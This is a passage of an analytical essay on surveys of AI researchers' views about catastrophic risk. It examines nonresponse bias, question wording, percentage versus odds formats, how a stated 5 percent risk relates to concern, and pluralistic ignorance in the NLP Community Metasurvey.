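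The median would fall if the refusers made up about 16 percent of non-respondents, and two out of 12 is 17 percent. Twelve people are too few to settle such a close question, since even if they had been a random sample of non-respondents, the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 48 percent. People who explain a refusal also probably have stronger opinions than people who just delete an email, so 17 percent may be too high. It could instead be too low because, as AI Impacts acknowledges, someone who says they have no time might have found the time if they were more concerned about the subject.

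### How to find out

The most direct way to address nonresponse bias is to get answers from people who would normally not respond. The commenter lilly proposed inviting a random sample of about 4,000 people and paying them more, perhaps $100 each. Grace replied that she had already tried $100 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". lilly found this hard to believe and asked whether the drop was statistically significant. In its later FAQ, AI Impacts agrees that paying some respondents much more than $50 would help measure the bias.

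Suppose a large reward raised the response rate to 45 percent in a random subsample, and the extra respondents were just unconcerned enough to bring the field's median down to the 5 percent borderline. About 52 percent of that subsample would then give "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5 percent, compared with 58 percent in the ordinary survey. The subsample would need about 650 responses, from about 1,450 invitations, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At $200 each, the rewards would cost $130,000, not much more than the roughly $100,000 that AI Impacts says it spent on rewards. It is uncertain whether $200 would be enough to reach a 45 percent response rate.

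The 2023 pilot, which compared a $50 reward with none, was a small experiment of this kind. If the money brought in people who were less worried, the paid group should have given lower probabilities of catastrophe. Grace and colleagues do not report that comparison. It would be a weak test, because even with 150 respondents in each group it could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 percentage points or more.

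A short follow-up would be cheaper. The organisers could pick non-respondents at random and ask each two or three questions that take a minute to answer, including the one about the five outcomes. About 250 answers would be enough to tell whether non-respondents were at 58 percent, like the respondents, or below 49. The subject of such a short questionnaire would be obvious, and people may answer differently when a question doesn't follow fifteen minutes of others. The organisers could allow for the second problem by sending the same short version to some authors they had never contacted. They would also need a high response rate, because people who ignored the follow-up might think differently from those who answered it.

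Each person received a private link, so the organisers should also be able to tell which signatories of the 2023 open letters took the survey, and compare their response rate with that of other authors of similar seniority. They could do the same for people who have publicly dismissed the risk. These comparisons would measure how much opinion affects response among outspoken people. The effect is probably strongest in that group, so its size there would give a rough upper limit for silent researchers.

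Finally, the organisers could compare people who responded at once with people who responded only after several reminders, since reluctant respondents may resemble those who never respond. This would take little work. AI Impacts reports that in 2022 the response rate rose from 8 or 9 percent to about 17 percent after multiple reminders, so nearly half the respondents needed prompting. If the same was true in 2023, each group would have well over 1,000 people, enough to detect a difference of five or six percentage points. Some people may have answered late only because they were busy, since most had just nine days to respond. But if the late group was clearly less worried, the people who never responded are probably less worried still. If the two groups gave the same answers, the critics' argument would be weaker, though people who ignore six emails may still differ from those who eventually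 answer.

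## How much the answers depend on the question

The results would depend on the questions asked even if every researcher had answered. There was a very large framing effect in the 2023 ESPAI survey. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they put that date at 2116.

Grace and colleagues treat such gaps as evidence that the forecasts are inaccurate. The gaps also make it harder to say what respondents believe. If a researcher would answer 5 percent to one version of a question and one in a million to another, neither number describes that person's opinion well.

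### Three versions of the extinction question

The 2023 ESPAI's three explicit questions about extinction differ by only a few words. The standard deviation in the table measures how widely the answers spread around the mean.

| Version (2023) | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 | 51% |
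| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 41% |

The loss-of-control result looks incoherent because its median is twice the median for AI catastrophe in general, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe.

The medians exaggerate the difference, though. Answers bunch at 5 and 10, so the median tends to stay at 5 until half the group answers 10 or more, and then it jumps to 10. On the general question, 47 percent answered at least 10, and on the loss-of-control question, 51 percent did. Different people answered the two questions, and chance could produce a four-point gap between groups of this size.

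Chance explains the 3.2-point difference between the means less well, since a gap that large would arise by luck less than one time in a hundred. In 2022 the gap was 4.8 points in the same direction, although only about 150 people answered each question. The wording therefore probably has a small real effect, mostly among people who give high answers. The top quarter of answers began at about 20 percent on the general question and about 30 percent on the loss-of-control question.

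One possible reason is that naming a cause makes an event easier to imagine. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations, and another group how likely this was to happen along with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though the two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. Mentioning a loss of control over machines may make extinction easier to imagine in the same way.

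Some respondents may also have taken "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as given and estimated only how likely it is to end in catastrophe. A researcher who sees a 25 percent chance that people lose control, and a 40 percent chance that catastrophe follows if they do, would answer the intended question with 10 percent (0.25 × 0.40). On the other reading, the same researcher would answer 40 percent without being inconsistent.

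Either explanation weakens AI Impacts' argument that answers to the two narrower questions can only understate the overall risk. A narrower risk can't be more likely than the broader risk that includes it, but the loss-of-control answers give some reason to doubt that people's estimates follow this rule when the wording changes. The median answer to the general question is still 5 percent, however, and that figure doesn't depend on the argument.

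The hundred-year version produced slightly lower answers than the general one, as it should. The drop was surprisingly small, because people who have thought hard about AI risk can give very different answers for different periods. In *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The sceptics put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1 percent, but they gave a 30 percent chance over the next thousand years to a broader set of AI disasters, which also included the loss of half the world's population.

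ESPAI's general question has no time limit either, so respondents like those sceptics would have given it a much higher number than the hundred-year version. The small gap in ESPAI could mean that most respondents expect any catastrophe fairly soon, which would fit a date of 2047 for HLMI, or that they paid little attention to the time limit. Asking another random group about the next ten years would help distinguish these explanations, since an answer still close to 5 percent would suggest that people were ignoring the dates.

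### What respondents had already read

In 2023, half of the respondents, 1,345 people, rated how much concern eleven scenarios involving everyday risks deserved, such as false information and worsening inequality, before extinction came up. The organisers could check for an order effect by comparing these people's answers to the five-outcome question with everyone else's. With about 1,350 people in each group, they could reliably detect a difference of five percentage points in the share who gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10 percent.

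Neither Grace and colleagues nor AI Impacts appears to have published that comparison, so the size of any order effect is unknown. Its direction is also hard to guess. Someone who has just expressed concern about misinformation and inequality may feel less need to express it again by giving a high probability of extinction. But one of the eleven scenarios was about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, which could bring extinction to mind.

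The everyday risks don't solve another problem with question order. The explicit extinction question came at the end, after respondents had given a number for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". People like to appear consistent, so the earlier answer may have influenced the later one. AI Impacts calls the 5 percent median robust because it holds across four questions, but each person answered two of them, always in the same order. Agreement between those two answers is weaker evidence than agreement between surveys of separate groups would be. But respondents didn't simply repeat themselves, because the mean was 9 percent on the earlier question and between 14 and 19 percent on the later ones.

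Grace and colleagues published one test of whether the examples in a question influence the answers. They asked 1,329 people how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave some of them a definition of that research with an extra example, reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' answers were almost identical. This suggests that respondents' views on research priorities don't change with every example they see. It is weaker evidence about their answers on extinction, because adding one item to a list of four is a slight change and the question didn't ask for a probability.

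### Percentages and odds

The most serious challenge to the extinction figures comes from a survey of the public. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which specialists and experienced forecasters held discussions for four months without changing each other's views much. Alongside the tournament, the team surveyed 912 members of the public, whose answers changed enormously when the team asked differently.

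The team recruited these people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They were college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, according to a post Williams wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. Answering in percentages, they gave median estimates of 5 percent for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Their AI figure was between those of the tournament's experienced forecasters (0.38 percent) and specialists (3 percent).

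The team then showed the same people a list of events with known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer again, this time in the form "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The new estimate for AI was 600,000 times lower than the earlier one of 2 percent, or 1 in 50.

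Karger's team changed the answer format and supplied examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The examples clearly had some influence, because when the team removed the rarest ones in a follow-up, several participants chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people might have been badly calibrated, or might only have meant that the risk was very low. In the second case, "1 in 30 million" is no more an estimate than "2 percent" is, and means roughly that the risk seemed as unlikely as the least likely example shown.

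Percentages can mislead in the opposite direction, because 5 looks small on a scale that runs to 100. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction and then put the probability at about 15 percent.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against using the odds format, "1 in X", to compare risks, because readers may take the larger number for the larger risk and think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. A survey participant who made this mistake might enter a very large X to express great alarm. But the paper also notes that percentages are awkward below 1 percent because they require decimals.

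Examples can also make an estimate more accurate, sometimes by raising it. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million, then raised the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The true rate is around 1 in 50,000. Lightning is a useful comparison for stings because both kill a few people every year, but there is no similar record to compare with extinction caused by AI.

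AI Impacts gives several reasons for doubting that the experiment undermines ESPAI. Grace knew of only one observation of the effect, which she considered extreme and surprising. She argues that even if the effect appeared among highly quantitative people, it would be unclear whether the lower answers were more reliable. She also reasons that the effect should lead people who think more about AI risk to cut their estimates sharply, because they would come across other rare events. But ESPAI's high-thought group gave slightly higher numbers than the low-thought group.

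The point about reliability is fair, but if nobody knows which format captures what people believe, the percentages are in doubt too. The argument from the high-thought group is weaker, because reading about AI doesn't involve studying lists of rare accidents, people who were already worried probably read more, and everyone in that group still answered in percentages.

Machine learning researchers would probably also give lower probabilities if asked for odds, but a millionfold drop seems unlikely. They work with small numbers, and at least some ESPAI respondents typed decimals unprompted. Those who had settled on a figure before the survey would have less reason to change it. Silent researchers who have barely considered the subject are more like the public in this respect, so the effect may be largest among them.

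A far smaller effect could still push the median on the five-outcome question below 5 percent. 20 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5 but less than 10 percent, and the median would fall below 5 percent if two in five of them would have given odds longer than 1 in 20. Grace's broader claim, that most researchers don't find catastrophe strongly implausible, is harder to overturn. About three quarters of respondents gave at least 1 percent on the general question, so roughly a third of them would have to drop below 1 percent to end that majority. This is possible, since half the public's answers fell to 1 in 30 million or lower.

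Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on AI researchers. In September 2024 Karger said the institute hadn't yet tried it on specialists or experienced forecasters. Karger also described a larger study, led by Pavel Atanasov, of how best to ask about unlikely events. The study used questions with known answers, such as the chance of dying from lightning, to see which format produces the most accurate estimates. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats worked better than others, but Karger did not know whether this would hold up.

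A future ESPAI could easily settle much of this by randomly assigning respondents to four versions of the extinction question, which would ask for either percentages or odds, each with or without examples of other risks. Fifty people per version would be enough to detect an effect even a thousandth as large as the one Karger's team found. The examples should include both common and rare risks, so that the list doesn't steer respondents toward an answer.

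### Two dates for nearly the same event

ESPAI's questions about timing show how much the same population's answers can change with the question. ESPAI defines HLMI in terms of tasks, and full automation of labour as the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Because occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The date for full automation of labour should then be about the same as the date for HLMI, or earlier.

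In 2023, the forecast date for occupations was 69 years later than the one for tasks. The gap was wider in 2016 (2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations) and in 2022 (2060 and 2164), so the 2023 result was not a fluke.

The answer format matters too. Half the respondents named dates for given probabilities (the fixed-probabilities format), and half gave probabilities for given dates (the fixed-years format). In December 2024 AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 data. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers before any processing:

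| Question (2023) | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

The median estimate of the chance that machines could do all human work within 20 years varied by a factor of 25 across versions of almost the same question. It was 50 percent among respondents who named their own dates for tasks, 30 percent among those who gave a probability for tasks, and 2 percent among those who gave a probability for occupations.

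Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The fixed-probabilities format may produce earlier dates because asking when something will be 90 percent likely implies that it will happen. Respondents who doubt it will can answer 0 percent in the other format, but in this one they have to name a date or write something like "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years.

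The survey team is also unsure why respondents gave much later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. Only the questions about tasks, which concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for full automation of occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs, such as a surgeon's, may make full automation seem more distant. Respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

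If thinking through particular jobs leads respondents to forecast later dates, thinking through a particular catastrophe might also change their extinction estimates. Respondents to ESPAI's extinction questions are not asked to work out how AI would cause the disaster before they give a probability. Doing so could lower their estimates by exposing obstacles, or raise them by making the disaster vivid, as in Tversky and Kahneman's example.

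Adamczewski treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and gives them equal weight. In this analysis, the median respondent sees a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. Adamczewski also replaces the mean with the median and fits new curves that pass exactly through each person's answers, though the new curves make little difference.

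The combined date of 2073 is a compromise between two groups of answers and hides wide disagreement. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1 to 60 percent. When Adamczewski looked at occupations alone, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed large clusters near zero and near 100 percent. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", but argues that some combined figure is necessary because readers will otherwise choose the one they prefer. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 preprint, six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither.

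### Which statements survive a change of wording

The extinction answers look much steadier than the timing answers, but the organisers also varied the extinction questions less. The three explicit extinction questions share most of their wording, and all ask for a single percentage. When respondents instead had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, the mean was only 9 percent.

All of ESPAI's extinction questions ask for a probability, and respondents predict later dates for HLMI when asked about it that way. Asking instead how many years it would take for the risk of extinction to reach 5 percent might produce more alarming answers.

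On all four questions, the median answer from the 2023 respondents was at least 5 percent, and more than a third of them gave at least 10 percent. The 5 percent minimum does not hold across surveys, since Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2 percent in 2019 with a less demanding definition of HLMI. "A few percent or more" fits every published median from the surveys of conference authors.

Other popular claims hold for only one wording of the question. Only the question about loss of control produced a median of 10 percent, or a majority who saw at least a 10 percent chance. The claim that researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 is true only of the question about tasks. Extinction is prominent in the answers only when a question mentions it, since few researchers in the UCL survey named it as their greatest worry.

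All the probabilities, including the most stable ones, come from researchers who answered in percentages. These researchers have not been asked for odds, so we don't know whether most would still give AI catastrophe at least a 1 percent chance if they answered that way.

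## Whether a stated 5 percent amounts to concern

Even taken at face value, the percentages need explaining, because researchers seem worried in one survey and calm in another. In 2023 the median ESPAI respondent gave AI catastrophe a 5 percent chance. In 2024 only about 3 percent of the researchers in the UCL survey named existential risk as what most worried them about AI.

The 5 percent is the probability that the median respondent gives to catastrophe, while the 3 percent is a share of people. Every researcher could consistently give catastrophe a 5 percent chance without calling it their greatest worry.

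### One researcher in both surveys

A speech recognition researcher might be nearly certain that AI is spreading misinformation and also think there is a 5 percent chance that it will cause human extinction within a century. Her answer to ESPAI's hundred-year question would put her among the half or more of respondents who see at least that much risk. In the UCL survey, which asked what one thing most worried respondents, she would write "fake news" and be counted among the roughly 97 percent who did not name existential risk. Both answers would be truthful, but a journalist could use the first to show that researchers fear extinction and the second to show that they don't.

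A researcher can reasonably put the risk of AI catastrophe at 5 percent and still worry more about other things. Spread evenly over a century, a 5 percent risk is about 1 in 2,000 each year, slightly less than the chance that a thirty-year-old in Britain dies within the year. Few thirty-year-olds would call that their greatest worry, but many with children take it seriously enough to buy life insurance.

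The two results would conflict if no plausible group of people could produce both, for example if most researchers named extinction as their greatest worry but the median probability they gave it was zero. It would also be hard to believe that only 3 percent named extinction if the median researcher was 90 percent confident it would happen within ten years. The real figures are far from both extremes.

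The higher ESPAI answers are harder to reconcile with the UCL result. About a quarter of the people who answered the general extinction question gave 20 percent or more. In the UCL survey, at most 8.4 percent named existential risk, alignment and control, or disempowerment as their greatest worry. If the two groups held the same views, at least two thirds of the researchers who gave 20 percent or more would name something else. The groups may well differ, since the UCL survey also included social scientists and people who only apply AI in other fields, and some answers labelled "malicious use" may have concerned catastrophes. But the gap suggests that even researchers who state a high probability often don't worry much about it.

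### Worries on a list and worries people name

When people can name only one risk, most risks get a small share of the answers. Half of ESPAI's 2023 respondents rated eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, from "no concern" to "extreme concern". The table compares those ratings, from Grace and colleagues, with two UCL results. The first is the share of respondents who picked each harm from a list, as Tech Brew reported it. The second is the share who named that harm in answer to the open question, from O'Donovan and colleagues. The categories match only roughly, and a dash marks an item with no comparable figure.

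| Risk | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern (ESPAI, 2023) | Picked from a list (UCL, 2024) | Named as greatest worry (UCL, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 86% | 77% | 8.8% |
| Manipulation of public opinion | 79% | – | 1.9% |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools | 73% | – | 10.6% (malicious use) |
| Authoritarian rulers controlling their populations | 73% | – | – |
| Worse economic inequality | 71% | – | 3.8% |
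| Use of personal data without consent | – | 65% | 4.0% (privacy) |
| Catastrophe from a powerful AI with the wrong goals | 30–71% | – | 3.4% (existential risk) |

Nearly four in five ESPAI respondents thought the manipulation of public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern, yet fewer UCL respondents named manipulation than named existential risk. The low UCL share doesn't mean that researchers consider manipulation almost impossible. The same drop appears within the UCL survey, where 77 percent picked misinformation from the list and 8.8 percent named it unprompted. When an open question asks for one worry, the answers spread over dozens of topics, so almost any single risk gets a small share.

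The last row is the closest ESPAI comes to measuring concern about AI catastrophe directly. Grace and colleagues give exact percentages only for the five highest-rated scenarios, but they report that more than 30 percent of respondents thought each scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern, including a catastrophe from badly set goals. That scenario ranked seventh of the eleven for "extreme" concern, behind bias in AI systems. ESPAI respondents therefore worry more about present and familiar harms than about catastrophe, as UCL's do, even when the organisers put catastrophe on the list.

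These ratings are also ambiguous, as Grace and colleagues point out. A respondent may rate a scenario highly because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both. False information may rank highest largely because it is already a problem.

### Extinction or disempowerment

It is also unclear which outcome the 5 percent refers to, since ESPAI's explicit questions count extinction and permanent disempowerment together. Billions of people might live on after disempowerment, some of them comfortably, but with no say over their future.

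AI Impacts chose the broad wording because it was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity's story, whether or not everyone died. It concedes that the answers don't show how respondents divided their probability between literal extinction and other outcomes, and that the probability they gave to literal extinction may be low, judging partly from their written comments.

Two researchers could both answer 5 percent, one meaning 4 percent for extinction and 1 percent for disempowerment, and the other meaning 0.1 percent and 4.9 percent. They give AI catastrophe the same probability, but the first thinks extinction is forty times as likely as the second does. Whether the second should be less alarmed depends on how bad that researcher thinks a permanent loss of power would be. The two may also be thinking of different causes, as AI Impacts notes. A researcher asked about extinction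 might think of an engineered virus, while one asked about disempowerment might think of companies and governments gradually handing their decisions to machines.

The scenario ratings are weak evidence of which outcome troubles researchers more. One scenario described AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful and reducing the role of humans in making decisions. It ranked tenth of eleven for extreme concern, three places below the scenario in which such a system causes a catastrophe. But a reduced role is much milder than permanent and severe disempowerment, so we can't tell from the ranking how researchers split their 5 percent.

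Another result suggests that many respondents doubt a common account of how machines would take control. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance". A researcher who thinks such behaviour unlikely could still give catastrophe a 5 percent chance, either because "unlikely" can mean a probability well above 5 percent or because they are thinking of people misusing AI.

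### What researchers want done

If probabilities and worries are both hard to interpret, researchers' views on policy might be a better guide to concern. ESPAI's organisers asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to how much it does now. Grace and colleagues report that 49 percent answered "more" or "much more" in 2016, 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023.

This shows wide support for reducing risks of some kind. The organisers defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities. Their examples included research on long-term existential risks, but also formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as intended, and policy research on maximising public benefits. Someone who cared only about unreliable medical software could sincerely ask for more safety research.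 Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing, because the question did not mention taking money from other research.

Support for safety research rose by 21 percentage points between 2016 and 2023, while the median probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5 percent. Either researchers became more willing to act on the same estimate, or their support had other causes, such as the problems they saw in deployed systems.

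Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI split almost evenly over whether AI progress should be faster or slower. Grace and colleagues report that 38.4 percent preferred faster progress and 34.7 percent preferred slower. More respondents chose "much faster" (15.6 percent) than "much slower" (4.8 percent).

About 58 percent of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5 percent chance, while 35 percent wanted slower progress. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress also saw that much risk, about 23 percent of respondents saw the risk and preferred the current speed or a faster one, which is about two in five of those who saw it.

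Researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent but stay silent are not necessarily careless. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey in which Bao and colleagues classed 41 percent of 2,352 AI scientists as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits. A researcher who expects AI to cure diseases may think that delay would also lead to deaths. Others may doubt that a slowdown would make AI safer.

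In the UCL survey, 40 percent of respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29 percent agreed, according to Tech Brew. But a researcher who is happy with the current speed could also disagree with that statement. In ESPAI, 62 percent wanted either slower progress or no change. The two results therefore can't show that researchers grew more cautious between October 2023 and the summer of 2024, nor do they give a firm baseline for the majority in favour of slowing or stopping frontier AI that Sandle reported in November 2026.

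Opinions about how fast AI should be developed are a poor substitute for opinions about catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues report that UCL respondents who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment more often than others did, but were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These may be different people, since only 5 percent of the group named either worry. Still, people who expect very powerful AI seem to be enthusiastic more often than fearful.

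### How people weigh a small chance of an enormous loss

If a large number of expected deaths were enough to show that a researcher is alarmed, almost any answer above zero would count as alarm. This argument is commonly made about an answer of 5 percent, since 5 percent of eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, more than any war has caused. But an answer of 0.1 percent still gives 8 million. Dietterich made a similar complaint in Scientific American about what ESPAI's questions could be made to support.

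Multiplying a 5 percent probability by the scale of the harm may show how concerned a researcher ought to be, but not how concerned they are. People who give that estimate may not trust it enough to act on it. They may treat any risk below one in ten as ordinary, or see nothing that someone in their job could do about it.

About half of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought AGI inevitable, so many people who expect AGI evidently still worry most about ordinary harms. This weakens the opposite argument, that researchers who rarely name extinction must think its probability is close to zero. O'Donovan and colleagues come close to making that argument when they interpret the open answers as a sign that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence.

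This second argument works only if people rank their worries by multiplying probability by severity. Suppose the speech researcher gives misinformation a 95 percent chance and extinction a 5 percent chance. If she multiplied, she would put extinction first if she considered it more than 19 times as bad as misinformation (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19), as almost anyone would. She named misinformation, so she must rank her worries in some other way, perhaps by how likely they are or how soon they will arrive. If she ranked them by likelihood alone, she would name misinformation even if she gave extinction a 90 percent chance.

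Both arguments therefore assume that researchers weigh a risk by multiplying its probability by its severity. Under that assumption, the two surveys would contradict each other, because if researchers' median estimate for catastrophe were 5 percent, far more than 3 percent of them would name it as their greatest worry. Unless the people who answered the two surveys were very different, either most researchers don't weigh risks this way or many of the 5 percent answers weren't firm beliefs. People are unlikely to worry much about a risk because of a number they made up on the spot.

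### Asking about concern directly

Organisers could tell these possibilities apart by asking for separate ratings of probability and concern, as newer surveys of other groups have done. They could then see whether people who give the same probability feel the same concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 AI experts rated the probability, the severity and their overall concern for each of 24 risks. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The study counted more than a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion as catastrophic, which is a much lower threshold than ESPAI's. The experts also went through three rounds of questions, so their answers are not comparable with those of authors who fill in a form once.

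Another approach is to ask how much risk people would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of national security experts. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which published one of the 2023 open letters on AI safety. A majority of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. The respondents were former officials and retired officers, so their answers don't show what machine learning researchers think.

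ESPAI could similarly ask its own respondents for the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept for the sake of AI's benefits. Among researchers who put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, one who would accept 10 percent is content with the risk, while one who would accept only 0.1 percent thinks it is fifty times too high, even if they would name "fake news" as their greatest worry.

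## Whether researchers say in private what they do not say in public

Nearly half of ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave AI catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance, yet few conference authors mention the subject in public. The essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* calls machine learning researchers' public tone "wildly out of step" with the idea that half of them see a risk that large. A commenter objected that the essay gave the numbers too much weight, since respondents may not have meant them as considered judgements.

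Researchers may answer surveys sincerely but hold back in public. ESPAI can't test this, because its results combine outspoken and silent researchers. Some silent researchers have nothing to hold back because they have never come across the arguments about AI catastrophe, but others may wrongly believe that they are alone in their concern.

### Pluralistic ignorance

Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people in a group privately hold a view and wrongly think few others do. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they and the average student were with drinking on campus. The students rated themselves less comfortable than the average student. They can't all have been right, because the average of their own ratings is the average student's rating.

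The same thing could happen in a research laboratory without anyone lying. Suppose six of its ten members worry about AI catastrophe, but nobody mentions it. Each of the six takes the others' silence as a sign that they aren't worried, and stays silent too. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that people who voice the concern as if it were shameful encourage listeners to treat it that way. It offers advice to people who already hold the belief, but doesn't establish how many researchers hold it and say nothing.

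Survey organisers detect pluralistic ignorance by asking each person whether they hold a view and what percentage of their colleagues they think hold it. In the imaginary laboratory the true share is 60 percent. If the average guess is 20 percent, members underestimate their colleagues' concern by 40 percentage points. If it is close to 60, they know that many colleagues share their concern, and something else must explain their silence, such as a funder's opinion. People can also overestimate, for example when two or three vocal colleagues make a rare worry look common.

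### What language researchers expected of each other

The NLP Community Metasurvey asked natural language processing (NLP) researchers both kinds of question. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues reported the results at length in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) and published a shorter conference version under the same title (2023). One reason they ran the survey was that young researchers may avoid a topic they consider important because they expect reviewers not to value it.

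The target population was the 6,323 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. In May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey, including 327 from the target population, about 5 percent of it. The organisers recruited through Twitter, mailing lists, personal emails and stickers at a conference, and promised a $10 charitable donation for each respondent. Fifty-eight percent of respondents lived in the United States, compared with 35 percent of the members of the field's professional association.

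Respondents agreed or disagreed with each statement, either fully or weakly. They had no neutral option, but they could call a question ill-posed or say they knew too little about it. They then predicted what share of the target population would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20 to 80–100 percent. The organisers averaged these predictions by counting each band as its midpoint.

| Statement (2022, shortened) | Agreed | Average prediction |
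|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
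| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

On average, NLP researchers accurately estimated their colleagues' concern about catastrophe. The method can detect large errors, since it showed that respondents overestimated support for scaling by 30 points. Respondents also correctly expected an almost even split on whether AGI should be a priority.

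The NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 underestimated by 16 points how many of their colleagues thought AI could transform society. But they made errors of the same size about statements unrelated to advanced AI. For example, 89 percent agreed that NLP research had been good for the world so far, while the average prediction was 73 percent. Michael and colleagues point out that people who are unsure may guess closer to 50 percent. Respondents also underestimated their colleagues' optimism about the future, which leads Michael and colleagues to suggest that pessimists may be overrepresented in the public debate. If these researchers were hiding any views from each other, they may have been hiding positive views of their work.

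An accurate average prediction can still hide pluralistic ignorance among worried researchers, the group that matters most here. Suppose the 36 percent who found a catastrophe plausible predicted, on average, that 20 percent would agree, while everyone else predicted 47 percent. The overall average would be about 37 percent (0.36 × 20 + 0.64 × 47), as observed, but the worried group would feel much more isolated than it was. The average would also be about 37 percent if the worried group predicted 50 percent and everyone else 30 percent, in which case the worried group would overestimate its size. Michael and colleagues do not appear to have split the predictions by respondents' own answers, although their data should allow it.

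Individual predictions were poor. Across all questions, people who were "slightly confident" in their predictions missed the true figure by 18.5 points on average, and those who were "completely confident" missed by 20.9. Part of this error comes from the wide bands, but many respondents must have had a mistaken picture of their field.

The 36 percent also covers only respondents, while the predictions were about all 6,323 authors, so nonresponse bias could hide predictions that were too high or too low. Chance alone could move the 36 percent by about five points either way.

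The wording makes it less certain what respondents were predicting. According to *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary by one of the organisers, comments showed that respondents had very different events in mind, including an AI system that fails in unfamiliar conditions and sets off a weapons launch. Other respondents disagreed with the statement only because it described something as severe as all-out nuclear war. A reader of the summary complained that "plausible" could mean a chance of 1 percent or more to one person and "not impossible" to another.

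The survey contains one rough measure of outspokenness. Eighteen percent of respondents, or about 59 people, said they routinely posted about NLP on Twitter. Comparing their answers on catastrophe with everyone else's would give a first idea of whether vocal researchers differ from quiet ones. But with so few regular posters, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 19 percentage points or more. Most of them also presumably posted about their papers rather than about catastrophe.

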